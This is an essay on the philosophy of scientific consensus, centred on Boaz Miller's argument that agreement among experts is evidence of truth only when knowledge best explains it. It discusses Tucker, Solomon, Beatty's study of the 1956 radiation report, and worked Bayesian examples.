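# When scientific consensus is evidence of truth: the conditions for knowledge-based agreement

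## What a scientific consensus is and why it might count as evidence

A scientific consensus is a very wide, possibly incomplete, agreement in a research community to treat a claim as settled. Scientists have reached consensus, for example, that HIV causes AIDS and that human activity warms the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US National Institutes of Health have issued statements of expert consensus to answer disputed questions with some authority, and courts appeal to consensus when the two sides' experts contradict each other. Most people who rely on a consensus in this way are practising deference, which means believing a claim, or acting on it, because experts agree on it, without judging the evidence themselves.

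People outside a field seem to have little choice but to rely on its experts. As the philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), a person who could weigh the evidence for a theory would not need to ask whether to trust the experts on it. Hardly anyone can do this. Non-scientists lack the training, and even working scientists lack the time to review all the evidence for a result in a neighbouring field. Checking whether the researchers followed "the scientific method" doesn't help either, because historians and philosophers have found no single method that all the sciences share, and it takes expertise in a subject to tell whether someone has applied its methods correctly. Outsiders can go only by the fact that the experts agree, along with a few facts about who the experts are and how they came to agree.

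Philosophers have long disagreed about whether consensus is a sign of knowledge. The Roman physician Galen thought that the endless quarrels among philosophers, compared with the agreement among mathematicians, showed that philosophers had no knowledge. Kant similarly argued that metaphysics could not be a proper science while its practitioners failed to agree. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, held that people need dissent to correct their views when they are wrong and to justify them when they are right. Paul Feyerabend, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, went further and wanted a constant stream of rival theories. On this second view, a field without disputes may have stagnated. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), concludes from this conflict that we should ask under what conditions consensus indicates knowledge, rather than whether it does.

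That seems right, and the two traditions are less opposed than they look. Even if Galen is correct that people with knowledge come to agree, it does not follow that people who agree have knowledge. Mill's point is about how inquirers ought to behave, so someone can accept it entirely and still want to know what to believe about a claim on which experts now agree, whether or not they have argued about it.

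### Agreement, belief and acceptance

On the simplest account of group agreement, a group believes something when most of its members believe it and they all know that most of them do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected with the example of two committees that have exactly the same members. The first discusses a question and settles on an answer, while the second has never considered it. Only the first committee has a view, even though the same number of members believe the answer in both.

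On Gilbert's alternative, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, a group believes a claim if and only if its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. They treat the claim as the group's position, reason from it when working together and defend it when speaking for the group, whatever they think privately. A member who breaks this commitment can expect reproach from the others.

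K. Brad Wray replied that this describes acceptance, not belief. Acceptance is taking a claim for granted when reasoning with others, whether or not one believes it. Belief is involuntary and comes with a feeling that the claim is true, whereas people choose to accept a claim, often because it serves a goal. Miller sides with Wray, and the history of science supports their view. In the eighteenth century, physicists who studied heat reasoned in terms of caloric, an invisible fluid. Some thought caloric was real and others regarded it as a useful device, but all used it in their work. Scientists may likewise keep a theory that has known anomalies because nobody has a better one.

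Defining consensus as acceptance makes it harder to treat consensus as evidence. Jennifer Lackey, another critic of Gilbert, observes that people enter joint commitments for many reasons, not all of which reflect what the group believes. Experts may decide to take a single public position to protect their standing or funding, or because they think the public copes badly with doubt. Such an agreement would probably have formed whether or not the claim was true.

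### How much dissent a consensus can bear

Wide agreements in science are almost never complete. According to Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, the philosopher of history Aviezer Tucker held in a 2003 paper that a consensus requires complete agreement among experts, though not among everyone, since some people still deny that the earth is round. Miller thinks this asks too much. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but universities teach the claim as fact, and doctors and researchers base treatment, prevention and further study on it. If so few dissenters were enough to rule out a consensus, there would probably be none in the history of science. Miller therefore says that a community has reached a consensus when its institutions have adopted the view and only marginal dissent remains.

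Tucker's position seems less strict in his book *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004). Godfrey (2025), in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, quotes a passage in which Tucker says that his approach does not require universal consensus. It allows dissent if those who agree are different enough from one another to rule out a common bias, and the dissenters are alike enough for a bias to explain their dissent. Tucker's example is evolution, which people of many faiths and none accept, while creationists are nearly all biblical fundamentalists and mostly American Protestants. He may be describing only the public here, and still require experts to be unanimous. But in the same passage he declines to let professional bodies decide whose opinion counts, and without some such boundary it is unclear whom "all the experts" would include.

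Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, reject the demand for unanimity on other grounds. They argue that requiring unanimity, or something close to it, makes scientists less open with the public and damages their deliberations. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and a minority that the others cannot easily dismiss improves that quality. They propose a version of Gilbert's joint acceptance in which even the dissenters agree that the process was adequate and that the conclusion may, to that extent, stand as the group's.

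Someone also has to establish that the agreement exists. For climate change, the historian Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of papers returned by a database search, sorted them by position and found none that were sceptical. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to rely less on a reader's judgement, so they wrote an algorithm that looks for clusters in the network of citations between papers. Their method relies on citations signalling agreement more often than disagreement. Jeroen Bruggeman and colleagues found that separating friendly citations from hostile ones produces different clusters, but doing so seems to require a human reader again. Shwed and Bearman dispute the criticism.

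### The likelihood ratio

Suppose that an outsider thinks a claim exactly as likely to be true as false, and then learns that the experts agree on it. How far should she move? That depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observed agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, she multiplies her odds by this ratio:

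odds after = odds before × P(agreement if true) / P(agreement if false)

Suppose experts have a 90% chance of agreeing on a claim if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Their agreement is then nine times as likely if the claim is true, so even odds become nine to one, or a probability of 90%. Someone more sceptical, who started at 10%, would reach only 50%.

The strength of agreement as evidence depends mainly on how likely the agreement would be if the claim were false. The chance of agreement on a true claim cannot exceed 100%, so the ratio can be large only if the chance of agreement on a false claim is small. If that chance rises from 10% to 45% in the example, the ratio drops to two, which takes the outsider from even odds to just 67%. If it rises to 90%, she learns nothing from the agreement. Alvin Goldman, a founder of social epistemology, applied the same test to a single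 expert who agrees with another. He argued that the second opinion adds evidence only to the extent that the expert is more likely to give it if the claim is true than if it is false.

*When Consensus Acquits* analyzes an extreme case in a model of judges voting on guilt. With some probability the bench is compromised, in which case the judges tend to agree whether or not the defendant is guilty. An observer who sees the votes but doesn't know whether the bench is compromised has to treat unanimity partly as a sign that it is, so unanimity is no longer strong evidence of guilt.

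In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén applies similar reasoning to science and concludes that a consensus with some dissent is often better evidence than unanimity. (He notes that what Tucker calls consensus is what he himself calls unanimity.) Among abstracts in climate journals that took a position on whether humans contribute to global warming, 97.1% endorsed the claim, and Dellsén thinks this plausibly supports it more strongly than 100% would have. He considers the hypothesis that, once a majority has formed, almost all the remaining experts adopt its view uncritically, whatever the evidence. This groupthink, as he calls it, would lead more naturally to unanimity than to a consensus with a few per cent dissenting, so the presence of dissenters is a sign that the others were judging for themselves.

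An invented example shows how a consensus with a few dissenters can be stronger evidence than unanimity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the experts on some question have fallen into groupthink. If they have, they endorse the claim unanimously 40% of the time, whether or not it is true, and never reach a consensus with a few dissenters. If they judge for themselves, they endorse a true claim unanimously 10% of the time and with a few dissenters 60% of the time. They never endorse a false claim unanimously, but they endorse it with a few dissenters 5% of the time. Overall, unanimity has a 16% chance of arising if the claim is true and an 8% chance if it is false, a ratio of two. For a consensus with a few dissenters, the chances are 48% and 4%, a ratio of twelve. An outsider who starts at even odds should therefore be 67% confident in the claim after seeing unanimity and 92% confident after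 seeing a consensus with a few dissenters.

But if the chance of groupthink is only 1%, the order reverses, with a ratio of about 26 for unanimity and still 12 for the other case. The example also favours Dellsén's conclusion in one respect, since a majority that forms before the rest conform would itself lean towards the truth. So his conclusion holds where conformity is a real concern and experts judging independently would seldom all agree. He himself limits it to claims on which scientists might plausibly be wrong, which excludes claims about the shape of the earth.

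### Ways of assessing a consensus

Outsiders cannot directly observe how likely the experts were to agree on a falsehood, so they have to estimate it. Miller sorts the existing accounts by whether they base this estimate on the evidence for the claim, the social features of the agreement, or both.

Oreskes's early work is of the first sort. She listed five hallmarks of a good theory (inductive support, successful prediction, survival of attempts to refute it, convergence of different types of evidence, and explanatory success) and argued that the theory of human-caused climate change has them all. Miller objects that the consensus then plays no part in the argument, since the five hallmarks would support the theory just as much if only a minority of scientists held it. An account of this kind may give good reasons to believe the theory, but those reasons do not come from the agreement, and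 an outsider who could check them would not need the agreement.

Social features are easier for a layperson to see. Tucker looks for uncoerced agreement in a large and varied group. The philosopher Helen Longino asks instead whether a community has public venues for criticism, responds to that criticism, has publicly recognised standards for judging theories, and grants intellectual authority only for ability and expertise. Goldman objected that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journal might meet these norms on a generous reading, while evolutionary biologists who ignore creationists might fail them on a strict one. Other critics add that a community can follow norms of criticism without anyone making the criticism that matters. Because of such difficulties, some philosophers combine the two kinds of evidence. Miriam Solomon ties justified agreement to the empirical success of theories,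 and Miller requires shared standards, converging evidence and social diversity together.

The philosopher Gasparri draws a second distinction, which groups the accounts differently from the first. Some accounts give signs for recognising a good consensus, and others give a procedure for reaching one. Oreskes, Tucker, Solomon and Miller offer signs. Longino offers a procedure, as do Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner. In Lehrer and Wagner's mathematical model, fully informed, rational agents keep revising their degrees of belief and the credibility they assign to one another until they all converge. Gasparri faults Tucker and Miller for leaving out this process, by which trust and belief spread through a community. Miller once answered that good procedures can still yield bad results, so one has to examine the result. He still thinks so, but in his 2024 book he treats the two approaches as complementary,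 because researchers need the procedure and outsiders need the signs.

Some signs of a reliable consensus, though, would make bad targets for scientists. Peter Vickers proposes that a claim is safe from future revision when at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community agrees on it, as with the claim that the earth has an iron core. He adds that scientists had better not know about the threshold, because if they aimed at 95%, they might reach it by coercion or by suppressing dissent, and that level of agreement would no longer be evidence that the claim is safe.

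### Trusting science as such

An outsider may not need to go to all this trouble. The sociologist Harry Collins was once associated with the view that local social factors decide how scientific controversies end. He now argues that people should trust a scientific consensus where one exists, because science has the practices and values best suited to empirical inquiry and its ethos makes scientists more honest and disinterested. He grants that biases and interests affect science, but argues that laypeople have nothing better to go on.

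In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar position, starting from a problem about democracy. Sound policy depends on science that citizens cannot assess, which seems to threaten the policy's legitimacy. She replies that citizens can reliably make a second-order assessment, judging the experts rather than the evidence. They can check whether the people testifying have recognised scientific credentials, whether the work was peer reviewed, and whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson applies these criteria to climate change and finds that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can do the same.

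Miller objects that criteria of this sort separate science from crackpottery, but proper science can also be wrong. In early 2020, the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns and similar restrictions would be ineffective and impractical in the UK, and the government at first did not impose them. Two House of Commons committees later found a degree of groupthink in this agreement and said that elected decision-makers should question and challenge the advice they receive. Miller concedes that the committees had the benefit of hindsight, but checking whether the advisers were real scientists would not have revealed the error.

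This does not refute Collins, whose claim is comparative. Someone who cannot tell a good consensus from a bad one probably does best to trust them all. But she is then in effect relying on an average over the whole of science, which is raised by textbook knowledge with a long record of success, and Miller agrees that such knowledge is easy to recognise. People seldom argue about whether to defer on textbook physics, but they do argue when acting on a claim would require sacrifices, when companies stand to gain or lose by it, or when political camps have formed around it. Pressures unrelated to the truth are most likely to have helped produce the agreement in those cases. The average is then a poor guide, and the outsider has to ask what explains the particular consensus.

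## Miller's argument that knowledge must be the best explanation of agreement

Experts may agree because they know a claim to be true, or for some other reason. Under Miller's test, an outsider may infer that the claim is true when knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement.

Miller argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge if knowledge is its best explanation, and that knowledge is its best explanation if three conditions all hold. The conditions concern shared standards, varied evidence and social diversity.

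The first step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. A court reasons this way when it infers guilt from fingerprints and a witness's description. Miller thinks no formal rule makes such inferences good. The court can infer guilt because it knows something about how people commit crimes. Likewise, an outsider who wants to explain a consensus needs to know something about how scientists come to agree, which she has to learn from history and sociology.

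Miller calls this step trivial, but it needs a qualification. Suppose knowledge has a 40% chance of being the explanation and each of three rivals has a 20% chance. Knowledge is then the best explanation but probably not the right one. So knowledge has to be much more likely than all its rivals combined, and the three conditions have to make it so.

Miller doesn't require the agreed claim to be exactly true. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, yet engineers use it for bridges and satellites because at low speeds it gives nearly the same results as Einstein's theory. A consensus on a claim that is approximately true in this way can count as knowledge.

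### Agreeing without knowing

Someone who glances at a stopped watch at the right moment gets the time right, but she doesn't know the time, since she would have been wrong at almost any other moment. This is veritic luck, which means being right when one could easily have been wrong by the same method. A scientific community can be lucky in the same way. If its members accepted a true theory only because nobody had thought of a strong rival, they could easily have accepted a false one instead.

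Miller's second rival to knowledge is epistemic misfortune, being systematically misled by evidence, bias or deceit that one is unlikely to discover. The available evidence may point the wrong way, the experts may share a prejudice, or different biases may push different experts towards the same falsehood. Miller's example is Darwin, who took the supposed mental inferiority of "savages" as evidence for human evolution. An upper-class Victorian may have been unable to see these people differently. Miller doesn't make the same excuse for Darwin's low opinion of women's intelligence, because Darwin knew women who were as able as men.

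Philosophers who analyse knowledge have paid little attention to misfortune. Its victims believe something false, so they lack knowledge on any definition that requires truth. But an outsider has to look for signs that something has misled the experts, because she doesn't know whether their claim is false. It hardly matters to her whether they could correct a bias by reflecting on it, as long as they haven't yet done so.

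In the third rival explanation, the experts know that their evidence falls short but present a common position anyway, perhaps to promote a policy or, as in Lackey's examples, to protect their standing or funding. Miller calls this a non-cognitive consensus. Dissenters may keep quiet for the sake of the group or defend views they don't hold.

Each of these mechanisms could have produced the agreement even if the claim were false, so each lowers the likelihood ratio.

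### The 1956 report on atomic radiation

Miller takes his example of a non-cognitive consensus from the philosopher and historian John Beatty. Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines a panel, mostly geneticists, that the US National Academy of Sciences asked to help settle how much radiation people could safely receive. The Academy published *The Biological Effects of Atomic Radiation* in 1956. The panel's statement gave the impression that its members agreed, though its geneticists disagreed widely about the safe range.

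According to Miller's summary of the study, the geneticists hid their disagreement because they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists did not present a united front, and because they believed that the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty. *Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage in which Beatty compares this view of the public to the attitude of parents who settle their differences over child-rearing in private and then give their children a single answer.

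Calabrese and Giordano (2022) go further in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, arguing from the private correspondence of four panellists that a third party wrote the panel's report to the public. This claim is contested, and Beatty's point doesn't need it. Both of the geneticists' motives would have applied whatever the safe dose was, so their public agreement gave the public very little evidence about it.

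Outsiders usually learn of a scientific consensus from a report like this one, so the case is relevant even if the dozen or so people who drafted it were not a research community. The case also shows how hard this kind of agreement is to detect, since Beatty's study appeared fifty years after the event. An alert reader in 1956 could perhaps have noticed that most of the people vouching for the statement were geneticists, who had their field's standing to protect.

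### Tucker's earlier account

Miller's account improves on one Tucker published in 2003. Tucker also asked when shared knowledge best explains a consensus, but he thought facts about the group were enough to answer the question. As Miller sets it out, Tucker requires that the consensus be uncoerced, uniquely heterogeneous and sufficiently large.

Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko fails the first requirement, because scientists who didn't support his theory of biological adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. The second, more important requirement is that the group be uniquely heterogeneous. This means that no part of it shares a property other than knowledge, such as an ideology, an interest or a common boss, that could explain why its members agree. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, where the experimenter can attribute an effect to the treatment if the subjects have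 nothing else relevant in common. We can attribute experts' agreement to their knowledge on the same grounds.

The size of the group matters because small groups are more likely to agree by accident and have less room for variety. In a passage that Godfrey quotes, Tucker says that if only four scientists work on a problem, their agreement doesn't imply that they share knowledge. Four people could easily have had the same teacher, for example.

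Miller sees this as an advance on Goldman, who gives weight to a second expert only if that expert reached their view at least partly independently of the first. Applied strictly to individuals, Goldman's rule counts against ordinary scientific teamwork, in which people divide the work and rely on one another's results. Tucker can allow the members of a laboratory to depend on each other as long as laboratories, disciplines and schools of thought don't all depend on the same thing.

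### Can unrelated biases produce a consensus?

Miriam Solomon denies that Tucker's requirements are enough. She uses the term "decision vector" for any factor, empirical or not, that inclines a scientist towards a theory. She argues from historical cases that consensus often forms when unrelated non-empirical factors happen to favour the same theory. If so, a large and varied group can agree freely without having knowledge.

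Miller agrees. People have many interests and hold views on many subjects, so groups that differ on most things are almost bound to agree on a few. He cites the old consensus that excess acid causes peptic ulcers, and attributes that consensus to several independent factors. His handbook review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, adds an example from outside science. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most basic doctrines, yet all reject homosexuality. He doesn't think their agreement makes this view more credible.

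That example is weaker than it looks, because orthodox religious leaders share a commitment to inherited teaching and several of their religions share texts. Tucker could therefore reply that the group was never uniquely heterogeneous. But we noticed what the leaders have in common only after asking why they agree. An outsider who looks at a varied group of experts can't be sure she has thought of every property that might matter, so she can't be sure the group meets Tucker's requirement.

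Tucker's own reply was about probability. Let C be the consensus, K the experts' shared knowledge, and B1 to Bn the biases of n subgroups. According to Miller, Tucker takes Solomon to be claiming that, other things being equal,

P(C|B1) × P(C|B2) × … × P(C|Bn) > P(C|K)

The left side of the inequality is the probability that every subgroup joins the consensus because of its own bias. The right side is the probability of a consensus if the experts have knowledge. Tucker thinks the inequality could hold only if each bias were very likely to lead to the consensus and knowledge were very unlikely to lead to it. He finds both suppositions implausible. The left side also shrinks as subgroups are added. If each subgroup is 90% likely to join, the left side is about 35% with ten subgroups and about 12% with twenty.

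Miller answers each supposition. Biases can be strong and point the same way. People with knowledge may also fail to reach a consensus because they misunderstand or dislike each other or communicate badly, so Tucker can't just assume that the right side is high.

He then argues that multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of unanimity, which is nearly always tiny, but a consensus doesn't require unanimity. If 100 people each have a 0.95 probability of believing a claim, the probability that all of them believe it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.0059. The probability that at least 90 of them do is 0.9885. If a consensus can include a few dissenters, adding more people doesn't make it improbable.

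This is a good objection to the formula, but it doesn't show that biased consensus is common. The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.95. If each person has a 0.9 probability of believing the claim, the chance that at least 90 agree falls to 0.58, and at 0.8 it is only 0.006. Miller's example therefore starts with a community in which nearly everyone leans strongly towards the same view, and Tucker doubted that unrelated biases often have that effect. The calculation also doesn't tie the 0.95 to bias, since a hundred people who each had a 0.95 probability of recognising a truth would agree just as often.

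The calculation also assumes that the 100 people form their beliefs independently, but people who share a bias do not. Suppose instead that they belong to five schools of twenty, and that each school adopts or rejects the claim as a block. If each school has a 0.8 probability of adopting it, the probability that all five do is 0.8 to the power of 5, or about 0.33. That is more than fifty times the 0.006 for independent individuals. At 0.95, grouping has the opposite effect and lowers the chance from 0.99 to 0.77. So Miller's assumption of independence understates his case when biases are only moderately strong.

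The inequality also leaves out how common biases and knowledge are to begin with. To compare two explanations of a consensus, we have to multiply the probability of the consensus on each explanation by the prior probability of that explanation. Suppose a certain alignment of biases would produce a consensus 90% of the time and knowledge would do so 50% of the time, so that the inequality holds. If experts have knowledge on half of such questions and their biases align in this way on only one in twenty, knowledge is still more than five times as likely to be the explanation (0.25 against 0.045).

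The inequality can also be false, as Tucker wants, when bias is the more probable explanation. If aligned biases would produce a consensus 30% of the time and knowledge 60% of the time, the inequality is false. But on a new and politically charged question, the prior probability might be 40% for aligned biases and 10% for knowledge, which makes bias twice as likely to be the explanation (0.12 against 0.06). "Other things being equal" may be meant to set the priors equal, but an outsider facing a particular consensus has no reason to think they are.

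Solomon can weaken the inference from consensus to truth without the inequality. She needs only to show that biases produce consensus fairly often, even if knowledge does so more often. Miller himself suspects that the formula misrepresents her view, since it sorts people into subgroups with one bias each, whereas the same person usually has several.

Tucker returned to the subject in a 2014 chapter, *Epistemology as a Social Science*, which Miller lists as a rebuttal. The chapter applies the Neyman–Rubin model to expert beliefs. This statistical model defines the effect of a cause as the difference between what happened to someone exposed to it and what would have happened to the same person otherwise. Using it makes Tucker's analogy with experiments more precise. To find out whether a bias explains a consensus, we would ask whether the same experts would have agreed without the bias. Showing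 that the bias was present and favored the consensus view would no longer be enough. It is reasonable to demand this of Solomon's historical cases, but nobody can observe what the same experts would have believed otherwise. We would have to find comparable experts who lack the bias, and on many questions there may be none.

I think Tucker is right that variety among the experts makes bias a worse explanation of their agreement. But as Solomon and Miller argue, variety alone doesn't rule bias out, and the arithmetic can't show how often it fails to do so.

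### The three conditions

Miller's way forward is to ask why variety among experts seemed reassuring in the first place. He answers that people from different groups tend to reach their views in different ways, and that when many different routes lead to the same claim, the claim is probably true. Heterogeneity is then a stand-in for varied evidence. It is an imperfect one, because a varied group may happen to rely on the same methods and data. Miller therefore asks for varied evidence directly, and ends up with these conditions:

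- Social calibration: the parties use the same evidential standards, formalism and basic picture of what exists.
- Apparent consilience: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the agreed claim, and no contrary evidence is suppressed.
- Social diversity: those who agree differ in interests, institutions, backgrounds and identities that could bias them.

Miller offers the conditions as a joint defence against luck, misfortune and non-cognitive motives, and doesn't match each condition to a single rival explanation. But social calibration mainly guards against luck. People who give the same answer for unrelated reasons, or who understand the question differently, might have disagreed if the wording had been slightly different. Apparent consilience makes it less likely that the agreement is an accident of one technique, or that one kind of evidence has misled everyone.

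Social diversity helps rule out the most alternative explanations of agreement. It makes a shared prejudice less likely, and it makes a convenient pretence harder to maintain, because people with different interests seldom benefit from the same pretence. A panel split evenly between geneticists and physicists would have had less reason to protect the authority of genetics. Diversity also makes agreement by luck less likely, because a varied community is more likely to think of the rival theory that would have changed everyone's mind.

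Miller insists that the conditions are separate and that meeting one doesn't make up for failing another, so an assessment has to cover both the evidence and the people who agree on it. For instance, if tobacco companies paid for all the studies concluding that passive smoking is harmless, varied evidence wouldn't make up for the lack of diversity among the people behind it.

Miller also says that each condition is a matter of degree, and that the more fully a consensus meets them, the more likely it is to rest on knowledge. This is sensible, but it makes the test less definite. He gives no scale for any condition and no way to compare a consensus that is strong on evidence and weak on diversity with one that is the reverse, so two careful outsiders could apply the test to the same consensus and disagree about the result.

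Miller's conditions don't rule out the convergence of biases that Solomon describes. An accidental alliance of interests could also shape which studies researchers carry out and which results they publish, creating an appearance of varied support. But this would take a larger accident, because the biases would have to mislead people with different interests, using different methods, without leaving visible contrary evidence. Solomon's objection therefore doesn't refute Miller's claim, which is only that a consensus meeting his conditions is likely to rest on knowledge.

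### Does it matter how the experts came to agree?

Gasparri thinks Lehrer and Wagner's model of experts revising their opinions supplies what Miller and Tucker leave out. Miller and Tucker dismissed that model as irrelevant to real cases because it idealises the experts. Miller assumes instead that scientists are "mostly rational at best", have careers and ideologies to protect, and each see only part of the evidence.

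In a simplified version of the model, one expert gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. Each then revises her opinion, giving a weight of 0.6 to her own view and 0.4 to her colleague's. After one round they are at 0.66 and 0.54, after two rounds at about 0.61 and 0.59, and they eventually converge on 0.6. They would do so whether the claim was true or false. Their agreement reflects their starting opinions and how much they trusted each other, so it deserves our confidence only to the extent that those opinions and that trust were well founded.

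This counts partly for Gasparri and partly against him. A series of reasonable-looking steps can end in agreement on a falsehood, so the model can't replace Miller's conditions. But it shows that the agreement may depend heavily on trust, and that an outsider who knows only the final opinions can't tell how heavily. Miller reports a similar argument from a later paper by Beatty, that a consensus on a theory implies that scientists trust one another's results but not that they have rigorously tested the theory, so the value of the consensus depends on whether that trust is justified.

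In his 2024 book, Miller treats assessments of process and outcome as complementary, partly because they draw on many of the same facts. To find out whether the evidence really seems to converge, one has to look at how researchers produced it and whether they properly considered other theories that could explain it. Someone judging the process would examine the same things. In Oreskes's 2019 account, for example, the outsider asks whether dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case and whether the community was open to new information.

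The radiation report suggests that the two kinds of assessment depend on each other even more than this. The published statement looked like agreement, and only a study of the panel's inner workings revealed the dispute. Gasparri's criticism is strongest in cases like this one, where the outward signs are what the experts wanted outsiders to see.

Knowing that the process was good isn't enough either. Some writers put special trust in a "hard-won" consensus, which emerges only after vigorous debate and a thorough look at the alternatives, so that even the sceptics concede that the evidence is strong. Miller points out that this assumes that properly conducted scientific debate tends to produce consensus. If Solomon is right that contingent factors produce both consensus and dissent, following the norms of inquiry doesn't by itself explain why scientists came to agree. We would still have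 to ask whether they agreed because of knowledge, bias or pressure to present a united front.

### When a consensus fails the test

A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be correct, and the experts may even have excellent reasons for their belief. Miller concludes only that such agreement adds no support to the claim, so an outsider needs other grounds for accepting it. If the consensus meets the conditions, the agreement gives her a reason to believe the claim beyond the experts' own evidence.

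"No support" is a little too strong, because the conditions are a matter of degree. Agreement adds nothing only if it would have been just as likely had the claim been false. A consensus that partly meets the conditions will usually have a likelihood ratio above one, but too small to sway a doubtful outsider much. A failed test is also not, by itself, evidence against the claim. Agreement counts against a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is false than when it is true, and a shared bias or a convenient motive doesn't usually make it so.

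Miller assumes that knowledge-based consensus is achievable in science, but says that only empirical research can show whether it is common or rare.

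## Agreeing on the same thing by the same standards

Miller's first condition requires social calibration, which means that experts share standards and assumptions. Without it, they may have agreed only on wording. Miller borrows the term from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who argued that people can pass on knowledge by telling each other things only if they mean much the same by their words.

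### Agreement on words

The 1994 United Nations conference on population and development in Cairo ended in a consensus document. Halfon (2006), in *The Disunity of Consensus*, treats this consensus as a way of "getting along" despite continuing differences. According to Miller's summary, the organisers achieved it mainly by standardising demographic data across many countries while leaving open the meaning of key terms such as "women's empowerment", "family planning" and "reproductive rights". A delegate who valued family planning because it slows population growth and one who valued it as a woman's right could both support the same text.

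That may have been good diplomacy, but it gives an outsider no reason to believe anything in particular about family planning, because a text that each side can read in its own way will attract support whichever reading is correct. But the surveys behind the demographic figures used standard definitions, so agreement about fertility rates could rest on knowledge even if agreement on the document did not.

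Scientists can also agree on a label without agreeing on a theory. *Constructing and deconstructing consensus*, a chapter from a sociological study of biochemists, draws on interviews from 1979 about chemiosmosis, the theory that cells use a flow of protons across a membrane to make ATP, the molecule that carries their energy. The theory's originator, whom the chapter calls Spencer, had published a diagram of the views of 18 scientists. It showed support for his theory growing between 1961 and 1973, though some never accepted it in that time. Some colleagues thought the diagram was accurate, but one scientist it showed as partly convinced objected that he was fully convinced that Spencer was half right.

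Almost every interviewee switched between a detailed version of the theory and a basic one. The detailed versions differed from person to person, while the basic version had so little content that declared opponents often accepted it too. Spencer's theory required a proton gradient between the fluids on the two sides of the membrane. One researcher doubted that cells needed this gradient but said he would still call the process chemiosmotic.

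The chapter goes too far in concluding that the consensus existed only in the accounts scientists gave of it. Spencer's early opponents thought that an unidentified chemical intermediate carried the energy, so if nearly everyone later accepted that a proton gradient helps to make ATP, they had agreed on something of substance. An outsider could reasonably defer to them on the gradient's role, but not on Spencer's detailed theory.

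People can agree on a number but take it to mean different things. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. A 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'* notes that the estimate was largely the same nearly forty years later. Lahn's *Boundary Objects* describes a 1998 study of this range by Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues, who found that modellers first used sensitivity to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how much it warmed. Reports for policymakers then used the range to summarise how much warming to expect. By 1995, when the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) presented the range to governments, it had come to stand for a measurable property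 of the climate itself.

A claim about the range of model results is different from a claim about where the true value lies. If every model leaves out the same process, the true value may lie outside the range of all their results. So when the same two numbers appeared in one report after another, scientists were not simply confirming a single finding.

Unlike the Cairo delegates, though, climate scientists could make their question more exact and gather evidence on it. In 2013 the IPCC declined to name a most likely value for climate sensitivity because different studies and lines of evidence did not agree on one (Pearce 2013). *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al. 2020) then settled on one measure of sensitivity and tested it against several kinds of evidence. According to *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*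 (Sherwood and Forest 2023), the IPCC concluded in 2021, with the support of a major assessment, that scientists knew the value much better than before. That agreement deserves more weight than the old range did, partly because it is clearer what the parties agreed on.

### What the parties have to share

Miller takes his list of what experts must share from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists normally work within a common framework, or paradigm.

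A formalism is a set of symbols with rules for using them. Physicists share the equation f = ma (force equals mass times acceleration). Two physicists who accept it, and who agree on the force and the mass, have to agree on the acceleration. Chemists use their notation for reactions in the same way. Scientists don't all have to use the same formalism, as long as they accept one another's. Organic chemists, for example, have an extended notation of their own.

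The community's basic picture of what exists might be that matter consists of particles. Its members can take this picture literally or treat it as a useful guide, as long as they all reason with it.

Evidential standards determine what counts as a good solution to a problem. In Kuhn's account, scientists learn them largely from model solutions. A physics student who works through the motion of a pendulum learns how to apply f = ma and what an acceptable answer looks like. Some standards are common to many fields; statisticians, for example, calculate an average the same way whether they study people or particles.

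### Fuller's objection

The sociologist and philosopher Steve Fuller thinks this is not enough. He distinguishes an essential consensus, in which a group decides on the same thing by shared standards of evidence and relevance, from an accidental one, in which each person reaches the same belief alone and for her own reasons. His standard example of an accidental consensus is an opinion poll. Pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way, and they can change the level of agreement by rewording it, so even a majority that is right could easily have been wrong.

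Miller agrees with Fuller that only an essential consensus can rest on knowledge. But Fuller also requires the parties to interpret their theory the same way, because he fears that a shared formalism may hide deep differences that emerge later. He would therefore class a consensus based only on shared formalism and standards as accidental.

Fuller also argues that each scientist's reasons for accepting a theory may be consistent on their own, but if the scientists interpret the theory differently, their combined reasons will probably contradict one another. He concludes that such a consensus is irrational as a whole.

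Miller replies that consensus is a matter of acceptance, not belief. Scientists who disagree about what a theory implies about reality can all accept it because it fits the observations. Their reasons for accepting it need to be consistent only with respect to their shared goal, even if their reasons for believing it conflict. A formalism also commits its users to more than Fuller allows, since anyone who accepts it has to accept whatever follows from it.

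This answers the charge of irrationality, but it limits what an outsider can learn from the consensus. If the shared goal is to fit the observations, the agreement supports the claim that the theory fits them but doesn't show that the theory is true in any deeper sense. The goal also has to concern knowledge, because experts who all accept a claim to protect their funding have consistent reasons too.

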